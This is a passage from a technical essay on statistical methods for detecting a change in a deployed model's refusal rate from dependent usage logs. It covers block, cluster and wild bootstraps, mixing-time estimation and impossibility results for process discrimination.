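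The number of lags b has to grow with the sample, but more slowly than √n, which is 200 for the 40,000 replies in the example. Even a b around that size would cover sessions spread over 60 rows but not users who come back two days later, about 5,700 rows on.

These tests cover a limited set of hypotheses. Romano and Tirlea (2020), in *Permutation Testing for Dependence in Time Series*, test the hypothesis that the autocorrelation at a given lag is zero. They construct series whose neighbouring values are uncorrelated but dependent, for which the unstudentized test rejects this true hypothesis with probability close to 1. The 2024 paper adds tests for regression coefficients, correlations between series, and monotone trends. A comparison of two weeks is a regression on a week label, but the regression theorem requires stationary regressors, and a label that switches once isn't stationary.

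The trend test does apply, since an unchanged model with steady traffic produces no trend. However, it is less sensitive to a sudden change than a comparison of the two weeks. A jump halfway through the log has a correlation of 0.87 with a straight line, so a z of 1.81 for the difference between weeks would shrink to about 1.57 for the slope. Neither paper covers KS or MMD.

For dependent data, the shuffling also adds little. Romano and Tirlea point out that comparing the same studentized statistic with a normal table gives a test that is valid in large samples. Both approaches need an accurate estimate of the long-run variance, which is hard to get from a usage log.

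### Blocks of time

The block bootstrap takes stretches of the log intact, so that neighbouring replies stay together. Hans Künsch proposed the moving-block version in 1989. For two weeks of n replies each, it works as follows:

1. Choose a block length L. Each week contains n − L + 1 overlapping blocks of L consecutive rows.
2. Draw n/L blocks at random from the first week, with replacement, and join them into an artificial first week. Do the same for the second.
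3. Compute the difference in refusal rates between the artificial weeks, d*.
4. Repeat many times. The p-value is the share of repeats in which d* lies at least as far from the observed difference d as d lies from zero.

Step 4 measures distance from d because any real difference between the original weeks carries over to the artificial ones. For a KS test, the operator replaces d* − d with the largest gap between F₁* − F₁ and F₂* − F₂, where the stars mark the artificial weeks. The operator doesn't need an effective sample size, because the blocks preserve the dependence at every point of the distribution function at once.

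The method assumes that each week is stationary, that the two weeks are independent of each other, and that dependence fades within a distance much shorter than L. Joining blocks of fixed length produces a series that isn't stationary, because the breaks fall at regular places. The stationary bootstrap, which Dimitris Politis and Joseph Romano introduced in 1994, avoids this by making the block lengths random. After each row it continues to the next with probability 1 − 1/L and otherwise jumps to a random row, so the average block length is L. Its estimate of the variance is somewhat noisier than the one from fixed-length blocks.

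Block length involves a trade-off. A pair of replies k rows apart falls inside a single block only some of the time, so the bootstrap reproduces a design effect of about

1 + 2 Σₖ (1 − k/L) ρₖ

where k runs from 1 to L − 1. Short blocks lose much of the covariance. Long blocks keep it, but a week contains few of them, and the estimated variance has a relative error of about √(4L/3n). Minimising the mean squared error gives an L that grows with the cube root of n. For an AR(1) series with r = 0.6 and 20,000 rows, the best length is about 47. For the log in which session pairs are spread evenly over 60 lags, it is about 200:

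| Block length (rows) | Design effect reproduced (true value 2.2) | Relative error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.19 | 4% |
| 60 | 1.59 | 6% |
| 200 | 2.02 | 12% |
| 1,000 | 2.16 | 26% |
| 2,857 (one day) | 2.19 | 44% |

An operator who doesn't know the autocorrelations has to estimate the best block length. A popular automatic rule, which Politis and Halbert White published in 2004, first estimates the lag beyond which the sample autocorrelations are negligible. With 20,000 rows, the cutoff for negligible correlations is about 0.03. The dependence within sessions in this log is strong, but interleaving spreads it over many lags, so the correlation at each lag is only 0.01. The rule would therefore usually recommend blocks of about one row, which is the naive bootstrap.

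### Whole sessions and whole users

A log of twelve replies shows the problem in its purest form. Four sessions, A to D, take turns, and the model refuses everything in A and D and nothing in B and C:

| Row | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Session | A | B | C | D | A | B | C | D | A | B | C | D |
| Refusal | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

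The refusal rate is 50%. Suppose each session independently has an equal chance of being all refusals or none. The log then holds four independent results, and the true standard error is √(0.25/4), or 25 percentage points. Resampling single replies gives √(0.25/12), or about 14 points. Resampling moving blocks of four rows gives zero, because every run of four rows has one reply from each session and so exactly two refusals. Every resampled log therefore has a refusal rate of 50%. Resampling four whole sessions with replacement gives the correct 25 points.

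Real sessions interleave less regularly, so time blocks usually lose only part of the session variance. But the operator has a session column, so it doesn't need to recover the sessions from the row order. The cluster bootstrap draws 4,000 sessions with replacement from the 4,000 in each week, keeps all the replies in each drawn session, and divides total refusals by total replies. It needs no block length and makes no assumption about what happens inside a session. It does assume that sessions are independent, which fails if the same person has several. Owen and Eckles (2012) note in *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* that the usual answer is to resample only the outer level. Here that means drawing whole users with all their sessions, which accounts for correlation both within sessions and between sessions of the same user.

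A permutation test can use the same units. The operator pools the 8,000 sessions and randomly splits them into two artificial weeks of 4,000. If sessions are exchangeable under the null, the test is exact for any statistic, including KS and MMD on single replies. Laumann, von Kügelgen and Barahona (2020), in *Kernel Two-Sample and Independence Tests for Non-Stationary Random Processes*, permute whole series in this way, treating each as one independent draw from a distribution with one dimension per time point. Scores may therefore drift within a series, which time-series methods that assume stationarity don't allow. Their kernel requires every series to have measurements at the same times, so it doesn't suit sessions of different lengths. Keeping the reply-level MMD and shuffling only the session labels avoids that requirement.

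Sessions are exchangeable only if their lengths, as well as their scores, have the same distribution. If a new interface makes sessions longer, the exact guarantee no longer holds, even if the model is the same. Studentizing with a session-based standard error restores approximate validity for the refusal rate. Neither session nor user resampling captures influences shared across users, such as a news story or a popular prompt. Resampling whole days does capture a short-lived story, but there are only seven days to resample.

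Regular users need separate treatment, because they appear in both weeks. For user u, let Aᵤ₁ be the number of refusals in the first week minus the number expected at the pooled rate, and define Aᵤ₂ in the same way for the second. With windows of equal size,

p₂ − p₁ = (1/n) Σᵤ (Aᵤ₂ − Aᵤ₁)

A permutation test for this sum swaps all of a user's data between the two weeks with probability 1/2, independently for each user. If a user appears in only one week, the swap moves their data to the other. The test is exact if users are independent and, under the null, each user's two weeks are interchangeable. Growth in traffic breaks the second condition because more users arrive than leave.

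The swap matters most for heavy users. A user might send 100 messages each week and get 25 refusals each week, when 5.3 are expected. The excess is 19.7 in both weeks, so it cancels in the difference. Resampling each week separately treats the two excesses as unrelated and adds 19.7² twice, or about 776, to the variance of the difference in counts. The naive variance for the entire log is about 2,008, so this one user would inflate it by 39%. A bootstrap avoids the error by drawing users from a single list that covers both weeks, so each person enters both artificial weeks the same number of times.

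### Users crossed with prompts

Replies grouped by both user and prompt need a different resampling scheme, because one user sends many prompts and many users send the same prompt. Resampling users keeps each user's replies together but separates replies to the same prompt, and resampling prompts does the reverse.

*The pigeonhole bootstrap* (Owen, 2007) resamples both users and prompts. It treats the log as a grid with a row for each user and a column for each prompt, draws rows and columns independently, each with replacement, and keeps the replies where they meet. A reply whose user is drawn twice and whose prompt is drawn three times appears six times. Many replies drop out because a given user-prompt pair has only about a 40% chance of appearing (*Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects*, 2018).

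The result is not exact, and no resampling method can be. Peter McCullagh proved in 2000 that no method from a very broad class gives an unbiased variance for the mean of crossed data, even in a complete grid. Owen derives the size of the error. Let σ²_U, σ²_P and σ²_E be the variances due to users, prompts and the remainder, and let ν_U and ν_P be the average cluster sizes weighted by reply, as in the design effect. The variance of a mean of N replies is

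(ν_U σ²_U + ν_P σ²_P + σ²_E)/N

and the pigeonhole bootstrap estimates approximately

[(ν_U + 2) σ²_U + (ν_P + 2) σ²_P + 3σ²_E]/N

The excess is exactly twice the naive variance. On film ratings from Netflix, where ν is about 56,200 for films and 646 for customers, an excess of 2 hardly matters. On the usage log it can. In the earlier example with 200 templates, if each user has only one session, the estimates for one week are:

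| What the operator resamples | Estimated design effect (true value 4.18) |
|---|---|
| Single replies | 1.00 |
| Users | 2.20 |
| Templates | 2.98 |
| Users and templates | 6.18 |

When two weeks use the same templates, the true design effect for the difference between them is 2.18. The two-way estimate is 4.18 when each template is drawn equally often in both weeks. Using this estimate would lower z from about 1.81 to 1.31 and hide real changes. Owen suggests subtracting twice the naive variance, which reduces the estimate to 2.18. The resulting variance can be negative in unlucky samples, and the bootstrap histogram remains too wide because the subtraction corrects only the variance.

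Owen and Eckles use random weights instead of drawing samples, which suits logs too large for one machine. Each user and each prompt gets an independent weight with mean 1 and variance 1, and each reply gets the product of its two weights. Weights of 0 or 2, with equal probability, give the most stable estimates. If the program seeds each user's random weight with a hash of the user's identifier, every machine assigns that user the same weight in both weeks without communicating. The method extends to more factors and remains conservative when every user and prompt has its own variance, but the possible overestimate grows with the number of factors. A variance component for a combination of k factors is overestimated by a factor of about 2ᵏ − 1, which is seven for three factors.

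As an example, they compare the lengths of 18 million Facebook comments by American and British users. The value of ν was 7.7 for commenters but nearly 27,000 for the shared web addresses, because some links attracted enormous numbers of comments. Reweighting only the commenters gave much narrower confidence intervals than reweighting commenters, sharers and addresses together. The national differences were significant in both analyses, but an analyst who reweighted only the commenters would have been far too sure of the size of those differences.

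Two-way resampling isn't always necessary for a comparison, because prompt effects that stay the same cancel. In *Uncertainty in Online Experiments with Dependent Data*, Bakshy and Eckles (2013) used Facebook data to simulate experiments with no average effect, and found that resampling several kinds of unit can be necessary to get near the nominal false alarm rate. In a usage log, resampling only one kind of unit can give too many false alarms when some prompts have effects that change between weeks or appear in only one week.

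### The wild bootstrap for MMD

The methods so far build new logs by copying replies. The wild bootstrap keeps every reply in place and multiplies its contribution to the statistic by a random number. *A Wild Bootstrap for Degenerate Kernel Tests* applies this idea to MMD on time series. For two windows of n replies, the test has four steps:

1. Compute the matrix of kernel values k between all pairs of replies, and from it MMD², including each reply's comparison with itself.
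2. Centre the matrix. From the entry for replies i and j, subtract the average similarity of i to all replies in j's week and the average similarity of j to all replies in i's week, then add the average over all pairs from those two weeks. Call the result k̃(i, j).
3. Generate a series of multipliers W for each week and compute (1/n²) Σᵢⱼ sᵢsⱼWᵢWⱼ k̃(i, j), where s is +1 for replies in the second week and −1 for those in the first.
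4. Repeat step 3 many times and reject if the observed MMD² exceeds the 95th percentile of the results.

Centring removes each week's average from that week's replies, so that a real difference between the weeks doesn't inflate the threshold. The paper describes this as subtracting the mean from the multipliers, which is algebraically equivalent. Centring is optional when the windows are the same size. According to the paper, the uncentred version follows the null distribution more closely, while the centred version usually misses fewer real changes.

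The multipliers reproduce the dependence because they are themselves autocorrelated:

Wₜ = e^(−1/ℓ) Wₜ₋₁ + √(1 − e^(−2/ℓ)) εₜ

where the ε are independent standard normal draws. Two multipliers k rows apart have correlation e^(−k/ℓ). For refusals with the kernel k(x, y) = xy, the sum in step 3 is the square of a randomly weighted difference in refusal rates, in which a pair of replies k rows apart contributes its covariance times e^(−k/ℓ). Pairs much closer than ℓ keep nearly all their covariance, and pairs much further apart lose it. Independent multipliers would lose it all, as shuffling does.

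The length ℓ therefore acts as the block length. The theory requires it to grow with n, but more slowly than n. In the paper's simulations, which use ℓ = 20, the test's false alarm rate was far closer to 5% than a permutation test's. On the log with sessions spread over 60 rows, where the design effect is 2.2, ℓ = 20 would reproduce a design effect of only 1.37, and ℓ = 200 would reproduce 2.03.

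The theorem for two windows requires dependence, as measured by a mixing coefficient, to fade faster than the inverse sixth power of the distance between observations. An AR(1) series meets this condition because its dependence fades exponentially, but templates in constant use violate it. If any two replies in the week have a 1 in 200 chance of sharing a template, and replies that share one have a correlation of 0.02, the templates add 0.0001 to the autocorrelation at every lag. Over the whole week, this adds about 2 to the design effect, of which multipliers with ℓ = 200 would reproduce only 0.04.

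The proof also assumes that the two windows are independent of each other, and it uses separate multipliers for each. Users and prompts shared between the weeks violate this assumption by creating covariance, which reduces the variance of the real difference but not that of the artificial differences. If the multipliers captured all the dependence within each week, the threshold would be too high and the test would miss real changes.

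The wild bootstrap omits both the variance that templates add within weeks and the covariance that they create between weeks, and these two errors can offset each other. For refusals, with ℓ = 200, it reproduces a total design effect of about 2.07. If the templates stay the same, the true value for the difference is 2.18, so the test is nearly right. If the second week has 200 new templates, the true value is 4.18, and the test raises a false alarm about 17% of the time at a nominal 5% level. The operator cannot tell from the bootstrap output which case applies.

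For windows of equal size, the paper has a version that pairs replies by their order in each week and gives each pair a single multiplier. This version requires only that the series of pairs mixes, so the two replies in a pair may depend on each other. It can therefore handle a Monday-morning pattern shared by both weeks if the rows line up, but not a user who writes on Monday in one week and Thursday in the next, because those replies fall in distant pairs.

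One can adapt the method to clusters by giving each user a single random multiplier, used in both weeks, instead of a series of multipliers that runs through time. The paper's theorem doesn't cover this variant, but if users are independent and none dominates, the statistic depends on a sum of independent terms, one per user, so the ordinary theory for independent data applies. Multiplying each user's multiplier by a prompt multiplier would extend the variant to crossed data, with the same upward bias as the pigeonhole bootstrap.

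### Few clusters and dominant clusters

All these methods estimate how much clusters vary by comparing them with each other, so they need many clusters of comparable size. This is a clear problem when the clusters are days. A bootstrap of seven days gives, on average, only 6/7 of the true variance, and the estimate is very uncertain. An operator who compares the resulting z with 1.96 will get a false alarm about 9% of the time, even if the days are independent and their refusal rates normally distributed. Under the same assumptions, multiplying the variance by 7/6 and using the t distribution with 12 degrees of freedom, whose cutoff is 2.18, corrects the false alarm rate.

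Permuting days avoids estimating the variance. To respect weekday patterns, the operator swaps each day in one week only with the same weekday in the other, which gives 2⁷ = 128 arrangements and a smallest possible two-sided p-value of about 0.016. With only the five working days, there are 32 arrangements and the smallest p-value is 0.0625, so the test cannot reject at the 5% level. The test is exact only if the pairs of days are independent, so the p-value is still unreliable when a story stays in the news from Tuesday to Friday and affects usage on each of those days.

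Very unequal clusters can have the same effect as few clusters. Suppose one business customer accounts for 5,000 of the week's 20,000 replies and 3,000 other users account for five each. The reply-weighted average cluster size is about 1,254, and 20,000 divided by 1,254 is about 16. When user effects dominate the refusal rate, these 3,001 users therefore provide about as much information as 16 users with equal numbers of replies. The business customer is missing from 37% of bootstrap samples and appears at least twice in another 26%, so the bootstrap distribution splits into clumps that depend mainly on how many times that customer was drawn.

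Owen and Eckles measure this risk by ε, the largest share of the data from a single user or prompt. Apart from a known upward bias, their variance estimate for either of two factors can be off by a proportion of up to 6ε. If the largest share is a template with 100 of 20,000 replies, ε is 0.005 and the error can reach 3%. With the business customer, ε is 0.25, and the resulting bound of 150% is too loose to be useful.

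More bootstrap samples don't help, because the log contains only one such customer. The operator can test that customer's traffic separately, using its own end users or sessions as clusters, and test everyone else's together. Giving every user equal weight also removes the problem, but the test then looks for a change in the average user's refusal rate rather than in the rate across all replies, a quarter of which go to one customer.

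## Mixing times and the limits of what one log can reveal

Block resampling and the wild bootstrap both have a length parameter that must be large compared with the range of dependence in the log. The mixing rate describes how fast that dependence fades, and knowing it gives an explicit upper bound on a test's false alarm rate. But the operator has only one log, and usually has to estimate the mixing rate from the same rows that the test compares.

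### Mixing coefficients and mixing time

Two standard coefficients measure how much the past of a sequence affects its future from m rows later. Khaleghi and Lugosi (2021), in *Inferring the mixing properties of an ergodic process*, define the first as

α(m) = sup | P(U and V) − P(U) P(V) |

where U is any event that depends only on scores up to some row, V is any event that depends only on scores at least m rows later, and sup takes the largest value over all such pairs. The second, β(m), is the total variation distance between the joint distribution of past and future and the distribution they would have if they were independent. (The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event.) α(m) is never larger than β(m). A sequence is α-mixing or β-mixing if the coefficient tends to zero as m grows.

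For example, suppose refusals form a two-state Markov chain, in which the next reply depends on the past only through the current reply. The chance of a refusal is 2% after an answer and 62% after a refusal. The long-run refusal rate is 0.02/(0.02 + 0.38), or 5%. Replies k rows apart have correlation 0.6ᵏ, like the AR(1) series with r = 0.6, so the design effect is 4.

The mixing time of a chain is the smallest number of steps after which every set of states has a probability within 1/4 of its long-run value, whatever the starting state. Here the chain takes longest to get that close when it starts from a refusal. The chance of a refusal t rows later is then 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.6ᵗ. This exceeds the long-run rate of 0.05 by 0.34 after two rows and by 0.21 after three, so the mixing time is 3.

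| Rows ahead | Correlation | α | β | Distance from the worst start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.029 | 0.057 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.010 | 0.021 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 0.006 | 0.0003 | 0.0006 | 0.006 |
| 20 | 0.00004 | 0.000002 | 0.000003 | 0.00003 |

The spectral gap gives another measure of the same speed. The matrix of transition probabilities always has 1 as an eigenvalue, and the gap γ is 1 minus the largest absolute value among the others. In the example the other eigenvalue is 0.6, so the gap is 0.4, and its inverse, the relaxation time, is 2.5 rows. For reversible chains, which look statistically the same forwards and backwards, the two times are related by

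(t_relax − 1) ln 2 ≤ t_mix ≤ t_relax ln(4/π*)

where π* is the long-run probability of the rarest state. Every two-state chain is reversible. The limits here are about 1 and 11 rows, on either side of the true value of 3.

### Separated blocks and thinned logs

An operator who knows β can use tests designed for independent data by dividing the log into blocks of m rows and keeping every second block. *Estimating beta-mixing coefficients via histograms* (McDonald, Shalizi and Schervish, 2011) gives a lemma from earlier work by Bin Yu, which states that the probability of any event concerning the μ remaining blocks differs by at most μβ(m) from what it would be if the blocks were independent.

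With m = 20, the two weeks of the running example leave 1,000 blocks, and β(20) is about 0.0000035. A permutation test that shuffles these blocks between the weeks at a nominal 5% level therefore has a false alarm rate of at most 5.35%. This holds for any statistic, including KS and MMD. However, the method discards half the data, which reduces a week's effective sample size for the refusal rate from 5,000 to about 2,800. Thinning the log to every 20th row has a similar guarantee but leaves only 1,000 nearly independent replies a week.

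The guarantee depends heavily on the rate. If the correlation between neighbouring replies were 0.9 instead of 0.6, the bound for the same blocks would be about 12, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. Blocks of 80 rows would reduce the bound to 0.005.

### Why a mixing time can be too cautious

A mixing time accounts for every event and every starting state, while a test on refusals needs only the autocorrelations of refusals. Suppose the log also has a dominant topic that switches between two values every 5,000 rows on average and has no effect on refusals. The chain that describes both has a spectral gap of only 0.0004 and a mixing time of about 1,730 rows. A variance bound based on the gap alone has to allow for a design effect of about 5,000, which would reduce 20,000 replies to an effective sample size of about four, even though the true design effect for refusals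 is still 4. The topic does matter for an MMD test on embeddings, because embeddings reflect it.

The worst starting state can also be very rare. Suppose an automated script occasionally floods the log for about 1,000 rows but accounts for only one row in a thousand overall. The chain takes about 1,380 rows to come within 1/4 of its long-run distribution if it starts inside a flood, but is already within 1/4 if it starts from a typical row. *Optimistic Estimation of Convergence in Markov Chains with the Average-Mixing Time* (2024) therefore proposes averaging the distance over starting states, weighted by their long-run probabilities. For a stationary Markov chain, this average is β(m).

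This less cautious measure is also hard to estimate from data. *On the Impossibility of Estimating the Average Mixing Time* (2026) gives a negative result for estimating it from a single stationary sequence when the chain may be any from a broad class. Intuitively, the sequence may stay entirely within one part of the state space, and then it contains no evidence of how long the chain takes to leave.

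### Estimating a mixing time from one sequence

*Mixing Time Estimation in Reversible Markov Chains from a Single Sample Path* (Hsu, Kontorovich and Szepesvári, 2015) gave the first confidence interval for a mixing time that can be computed from one observed sequence alone. Its basic estimator counts how often each state follows each other state, relies on reversibility to turn the counts into a symmetric matrix, and computes the spectral gap from the matrix's eigenvalues.

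In an extended paper with the same title, Hsu, Kontorovich and colleagues (2017) show that a sequence of about 1/(π*γ) steps is enough to estimate the gap γ to within a constant factor, ignoring logarithmic factors. For the two-state refusal chain this is about 50 rows. For the script that floods the log, π* and γ are both about 0.001, so it is about a million rows, or 50 weeks. That is also the average distance between floods, and an operator cannot tell how long a flood lasts from a log that doesn't contain one.

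The improved estimator reaches this efficiency by thinning the log. If the gap is 0.001, an estimate with an error of 0.05 is meaningless. But if the operator keeps only every 512th row, the gap of the thinned chain is about 0.40, and an error of 0.05 there corresponds to an original gap between about 0.0008 and 0.0012. The procedure doubles the spacing between kept rows until the estimated gap exceeds 0.31, then converts that estimate to the gap of the original chain.

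Hsu and colleagues prove that no method can avoid the need for long sequences. For some chains with d states, every estimator needs at least about d log(d)/γ steps, even when all states are almost equally common. This is an average of about log(d)/γ visits to each state.

The error formula for the basic estimator has π* and γ in its denominator, so an operator who knows neither cannot use it to compute a confidence interval. The 2015 paper solves this with the Markov property. The transitions out of a state are independent draws from one distribution, so the accuracy of the estimated transition probabilities depends on the number of visits to that state, which the operator can count. The resulting interval narrows roughly as 1/√n.

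Conversations are not reversible, since greetings come at the start and complaints about a refusal come after it. Without reversibility, the error of the simplest version of the 2015 approach shrinks only as n^(−1/(2d)), where d is the number of states. With five states, halving the error would take 1,024 times as much data.

Wolfer (2019), in *Mixing Time Estimation in Ergodic Markov Chains from a Single Trajectory*, avoids both reversibility and eigenvalues. For each number of steps s, let κₛ be the largest total variation distance between where the chain goes in s steps from one state and where it goes from another. He takes the largest value of (1 − κₛ)/s over all s, here called c, and proves that

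0.5/c ≤ t_mix ≤ 2.39/c

For the refusal chain, κₛ is 0.6ˢ, so c is 0.4 and the limits are 1.25 and 6 rows, which are tighter than those from the spectral gap. Wolfer's confidence interval depends on quantities the operator can observe, mainly how often the log visits its least-visited state. Ignoring constants and logarithms, his method needs about d × t_mix²/π* rows to estimate the mixing time within a factor of three. That is about 360 rows for the refusal chain and 360,000 for a chain with the same mixing time and 200 equally common states.

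These results are useful for a yes/no score that is a Markov chain, but they help little if the state is the text itself. If a week contains 20,000 different prompts, the lower bound requires at least several hundred thousand rows, up to a constant factor, and a longer log would also contain new prompts. In Wolfer's interval, a state visited only once contributes an error term proportional to √d. For 20,000 states, √d is about 141, while the quantity being estimated lies between 0 and 1.

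Embeddings replace the list of states with a continuous space. *Minimax estimation of the pseudo-spectral gap of continuous Markov chains* (2026) estimates a version of the gap in this setting and uses the estimate to build a confidence interval for a mean without knowing the true gap. But the guarantee holds only when log n exceeds a constant that depends on the chain's dimension and smoothness. If that constant were 20, it would take more than 485 million rows. The paper describes the interval as essentially asymptotic.

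### Estimating mixing coefficients directly

McDonald and colleagues estimate β without assuming a Markov chain. They build one histogram of runs of d consecutive scores and another of pairs of these runs, a rows apart. If the two runs in a pair were independent, the second histogram would equal the product of the first with itself. The estimate of β(a) is half the sum of the absolute differences between the second histogram and that product. For the refusal chain with d = 1 and a = 1, two refusals in a row have probability 0.031, against 0.0025 under independence. The absolute difference is 0.0285 in each of the four cells, so β(1) is half their sum, or 0.057.

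If the scores depend only on the last d rows, the error of this estimator shrinks almost as fast as 1/√n. Otherwise d has to grow with the log, and McDonald and colleagues prove only that the estimate eventually converges. For a week of 20,000 rows, their growth rate gives a d of about six, up to a constant factor, while sessions in the interleaved example spread over 60 rows. With more bins and longer runs, the second histogram soon has more cells than the log has rows. If the operator sorts reply lengths into ten equally common bins and uses runs of three, it has a million cells. Even if all 20,000 replies were independent, most cells would be empty and the estimate of β would be about 0.98 instead of zero.

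In the yes/no case, sampling noise alone gives an estimated β of about 0.0005 in a week of independent replies, because the method adds up absolute differences. The block test above needed β(20) to be around 0.000003. Multiplying 0.0005 by 1,000 blocks gives an error bound of 0.5, so the operator cannot use the estimate to confirm that the test is safe. They would have to fit an exponential curve to the first few lags and assume it continues, which is again a parametric model.

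Khaleghi and Lugosi write that they could not verify some of the main claims of McDonald and colleagues because the presentation was imprecise, and they don't build on those claims. They construct their own estimators for the sums of all the α and β coefficients. Their estimators only need the sequence to be stationary and ergodic, which means that the frequency of every pattern settles to a constant. If the true sum is infinite, the estimate grows without limit.

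This result is strong, but it gives no convergence rate. *Estimating the Mixing Coefficients of Geometrically Ergodic Markov Processes* (2024) states that no rate exists for stationary ergodic processes in general, but obtains rates for Markov processes whose dependence fades exponentially. Its method can estimate many coefficients at once, but only up to a lag that grows with the logarithm of n. Dependence in a usage log may last well beyond that lag.

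### Interleaved sessions, returning users and reused prompts

Interleaving breaks the Markov assumption even for refusals, because the next row depends on all the open sessions and a proper Markov state would have to include each of them. In the log where session pairs spread evenly over 60 lags, a fitted two-state chain would have a mixing time of one row and miss nearly all the dependence, just as the lag-1 formula does. Sorting the log by session removes the problem but leaves thousands of short sequences, which the cluster methods can handle without a mixing time.

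Returning users and reused prompts cause a different problem. The dependence from templates in constant use, which already violated the conditions of the wild bootstrap, doesn't fade with distance in the log. If template effects are drawn at random, α(m) doesn't tend to zero, so none of the theorems about mixing sequences apply.

Whether such permanent effects matter depends on what we hold fixed. Ryabko (2019), in *Asymptotic nonparametric statistical analysis of stationary time series*, uses a classical theorem to explain that every stationary process is a mixture of ergodic ones. We can think of one ergodic process as being drawn at random before the log begins, so the operator sees only that one. Here the draw would set the 200 template effects. If we hold those effects fixed and templates arrive at random, replies to them can be independent, and both weeks have the same expected refusal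 rate, which is another form of the cancellation of shared template effects.

The harmful effects are therefore those that last about as long as a window, such as a template that customers use for ten days. In a two-week log, they look the same as a change in the model, however many rows the log contains. McDonald and colleagues write that, under ergodicity alone, "one is always effectively in an n=1 situation".

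### Ryabko's theorem

Ryabko (2008), in *An impossibility result for process discrimination*, proves that this problem has no solution without further assumptions. A procedure receives two binary sequences, generated independently of each other, and reports whether they come from the same process. It is asymptotically correct if its probability of error tends to zero as the sequences grow. No procedure is asymptotically correct for all stationary ergodic processes, or even for the smaller class of B-processes, which are the limits, in a suitable distance, of Markov processes with finite memory.

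The proof takes any proposed procedure and builds a single process on which its reports never settle:

1. A hidden counter rises by one at each step with a small probability and otherwise returns to zero. The first process outputs 1 whatever the counter's value. Two runs of it are identical, so a correct procedure must almost certainly report "same" by some time t₀.
2. Two new processes behave identically until the counter passes a level it cannot reach by t₀. Above that level, one outputs zeros and the other ones. They are different processes, so the procedure must report "different" by some later time t₁.
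3. A combined process contains both, with a hidden switch that selects one of them at random. The switch keeps its setting until the counter passes a level that it cannot reach by t₁. Two independent runs have different settings half the time, so at t₁ the procedure reports "different" about half the time, although both runs come from the same process.
4. Since it is the same process, the procedure must return to "same" by some time t₂. Repeating steps 2 and 3 at ever higher levels gives a process on which the procedure changes its report forever.

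In a usage log, the switch could be a condition that changes once a year, such as which large customer dominates the traffic. Two windows can fall on opposite sides of that change even though the process that governs such changes stays the same. In his 2019 book, Ryabko traces the result to the lack of any guaranteed speed of convergence. An estimated distance between two samples can fall towards zero, level off for any length of time, and then fall again, so nobody can tell from the data whether a plateau is permanent.

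The theorem concerns what a procedure can guarantee for every process in a very large class. It doesn't show that a session-based test fails on any particular log. Several related problems can be solved. Ryabko shows how to estimate a distance between two stationary ergodic processes by comparing the frequencies of all patterns of length 1, 2, 3 and so on, with less weight on longer patterns. The estimate converges to the true distance, but the operator never knows when it is small enough to count as zero.

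Given samples from two different processes, one can also tell which process a third sample is closer to. An operator with old logs from two known model versions could use this to classify this week's log, though differences in traffic would also affect the result. An operator who knows that exactly one change happened can locate it. But no test can decide in general whether a change happened at all, which is what the operator wants to know.

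Testing becomes possible again if one limits how slowly dependence can fade. For a yes/no score, the covariance between two replies m rows apart cannot exceed α(m), by the definition of α. So the variance of a refusal rate p from n replies satisfies

Var(p̂) ≤ [p(1 − p) + 2 Σₘ α(m)]/n

If the operator assumes that the α coefficients sum to at most 0.07, then at p = 5% the design effect is at most about 4. The two-state chain almost exactly reaches this limit. Testing also becomes possible again if the operator assumes independence, a parametric model, or only that different users are independent of each other.

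Ryabko objects that mixing conditions are hard to judge informally and impossible to verify when the alternative is stationarity in general. Khaleghi and Lugosi later weakened this objection with a consistent test of whether the sum of the α-mixing coefficients is below a chosen threshold. But their test gives no error guarantee for a log of any particular length, so analysts still have to use their knowledge of the users and the product to set a limit on the dependence.

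### Drift and stationarity

So far, "no change" has meant that both windows come from one stationary process. This definition may not match what the operator wants to know.

Read (2018), in *Concept-drifting Data Streams are Time Series*, argues that drift and dependence cannot be separated. Suppose the model switches from one version to another at an unknown moment, and replies are independent given the version. Earlier replies are evidence about which version is running, so they help to predict the next reply. Averaged over the possible times of the switch, the replies are therefore dependent. The argument requires the time of the switch to be random. If it is a fixed but unknown date, the same replies are independent, with one distribution before the switch and another after it. Data from one log cannot settle which description is right, but the description determines whether a test should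 treat the change as noise or as a signal.

Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023), in *A Remark on Concept Drift for Dependent Data*, give examples in which every run of a process changes but the distribution at each time stays the same. One process starts at +1 or −1 with equal probability and changes sign exactly once, at a random time. Every run contains an obvious jump, but both values are equally likely at any fixed time, so the process is stationary. In another example, a rule for labelling data changes completely after every N steps, with each new rule drawn from the same distribution. The distribution at each time is again constant, and the process satisfies a very strong mixing condition because data more than N steps apart are independent.

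The second example resembles a provider that replaces its model every Monday with a random choice from a set of similar models. The refusal rate goes up some weeks and down others, with no long-run trend. Over many months this sequence is stationary, and a block bootstrap with blocks of several months would correctly count the weekly differences as ordinary variation. But the model did change on Monday, and that change can break a customer's application even if such changes are typical.

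Hinder and colleagues found that a kernel change-point detector located the jump in the one-jump process to within two samples, whether or not the process was stationary. Two standard tests for stationarity, the augmented Dickey-Fuller and KPSS tests, gave p-values that did not differ between the stationary and non-stationary versions. All these methods depend on the single path they receive, not on the distribution over possible paths.

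Many independent streams restore the connection between drift and non-stationarity. Hinder and colleagues prove that if one takes a single observation at a random time from each of many independent, identically distributed processes, the resulting sample shows drift exactly when the processes are not stationary. In a log, the streams could be users. People change their habits at different times, so those changes average out, while a change in the model affects everyone at once. The users are then independent only given the model's history, which is what the operator needs because that history is being tested. News stories remain a problem because they also affect everyone at once.

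For a single stream, the paper proposes a different criterion, which it calls consistency. The analyst first chooses a family of acceptable patterns, such as a weekly cycle plus a linear trend. A path is consistent if one member of the family fits the whole path as well as separate members fit its parts. In simulations with 1,000 runs per setting, MMD and two other kernel detectors could tell changed paths from unchanged ones only when the change was a jump without a trend or an extreme slowing of a cycle. The paper's method also detected a shift in the timing of a cycle, which no other method did. However, the method depends on the chosen family, and the simulations gave it a suitable one.

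### How mean shifts imitate autocorrelation

Real changes can also distort the estimates of dependence that a corrected test uses. If the scores are independent noise around a mean that changes occasionally, neighbouring scores usually share a mean, so they look correlated.

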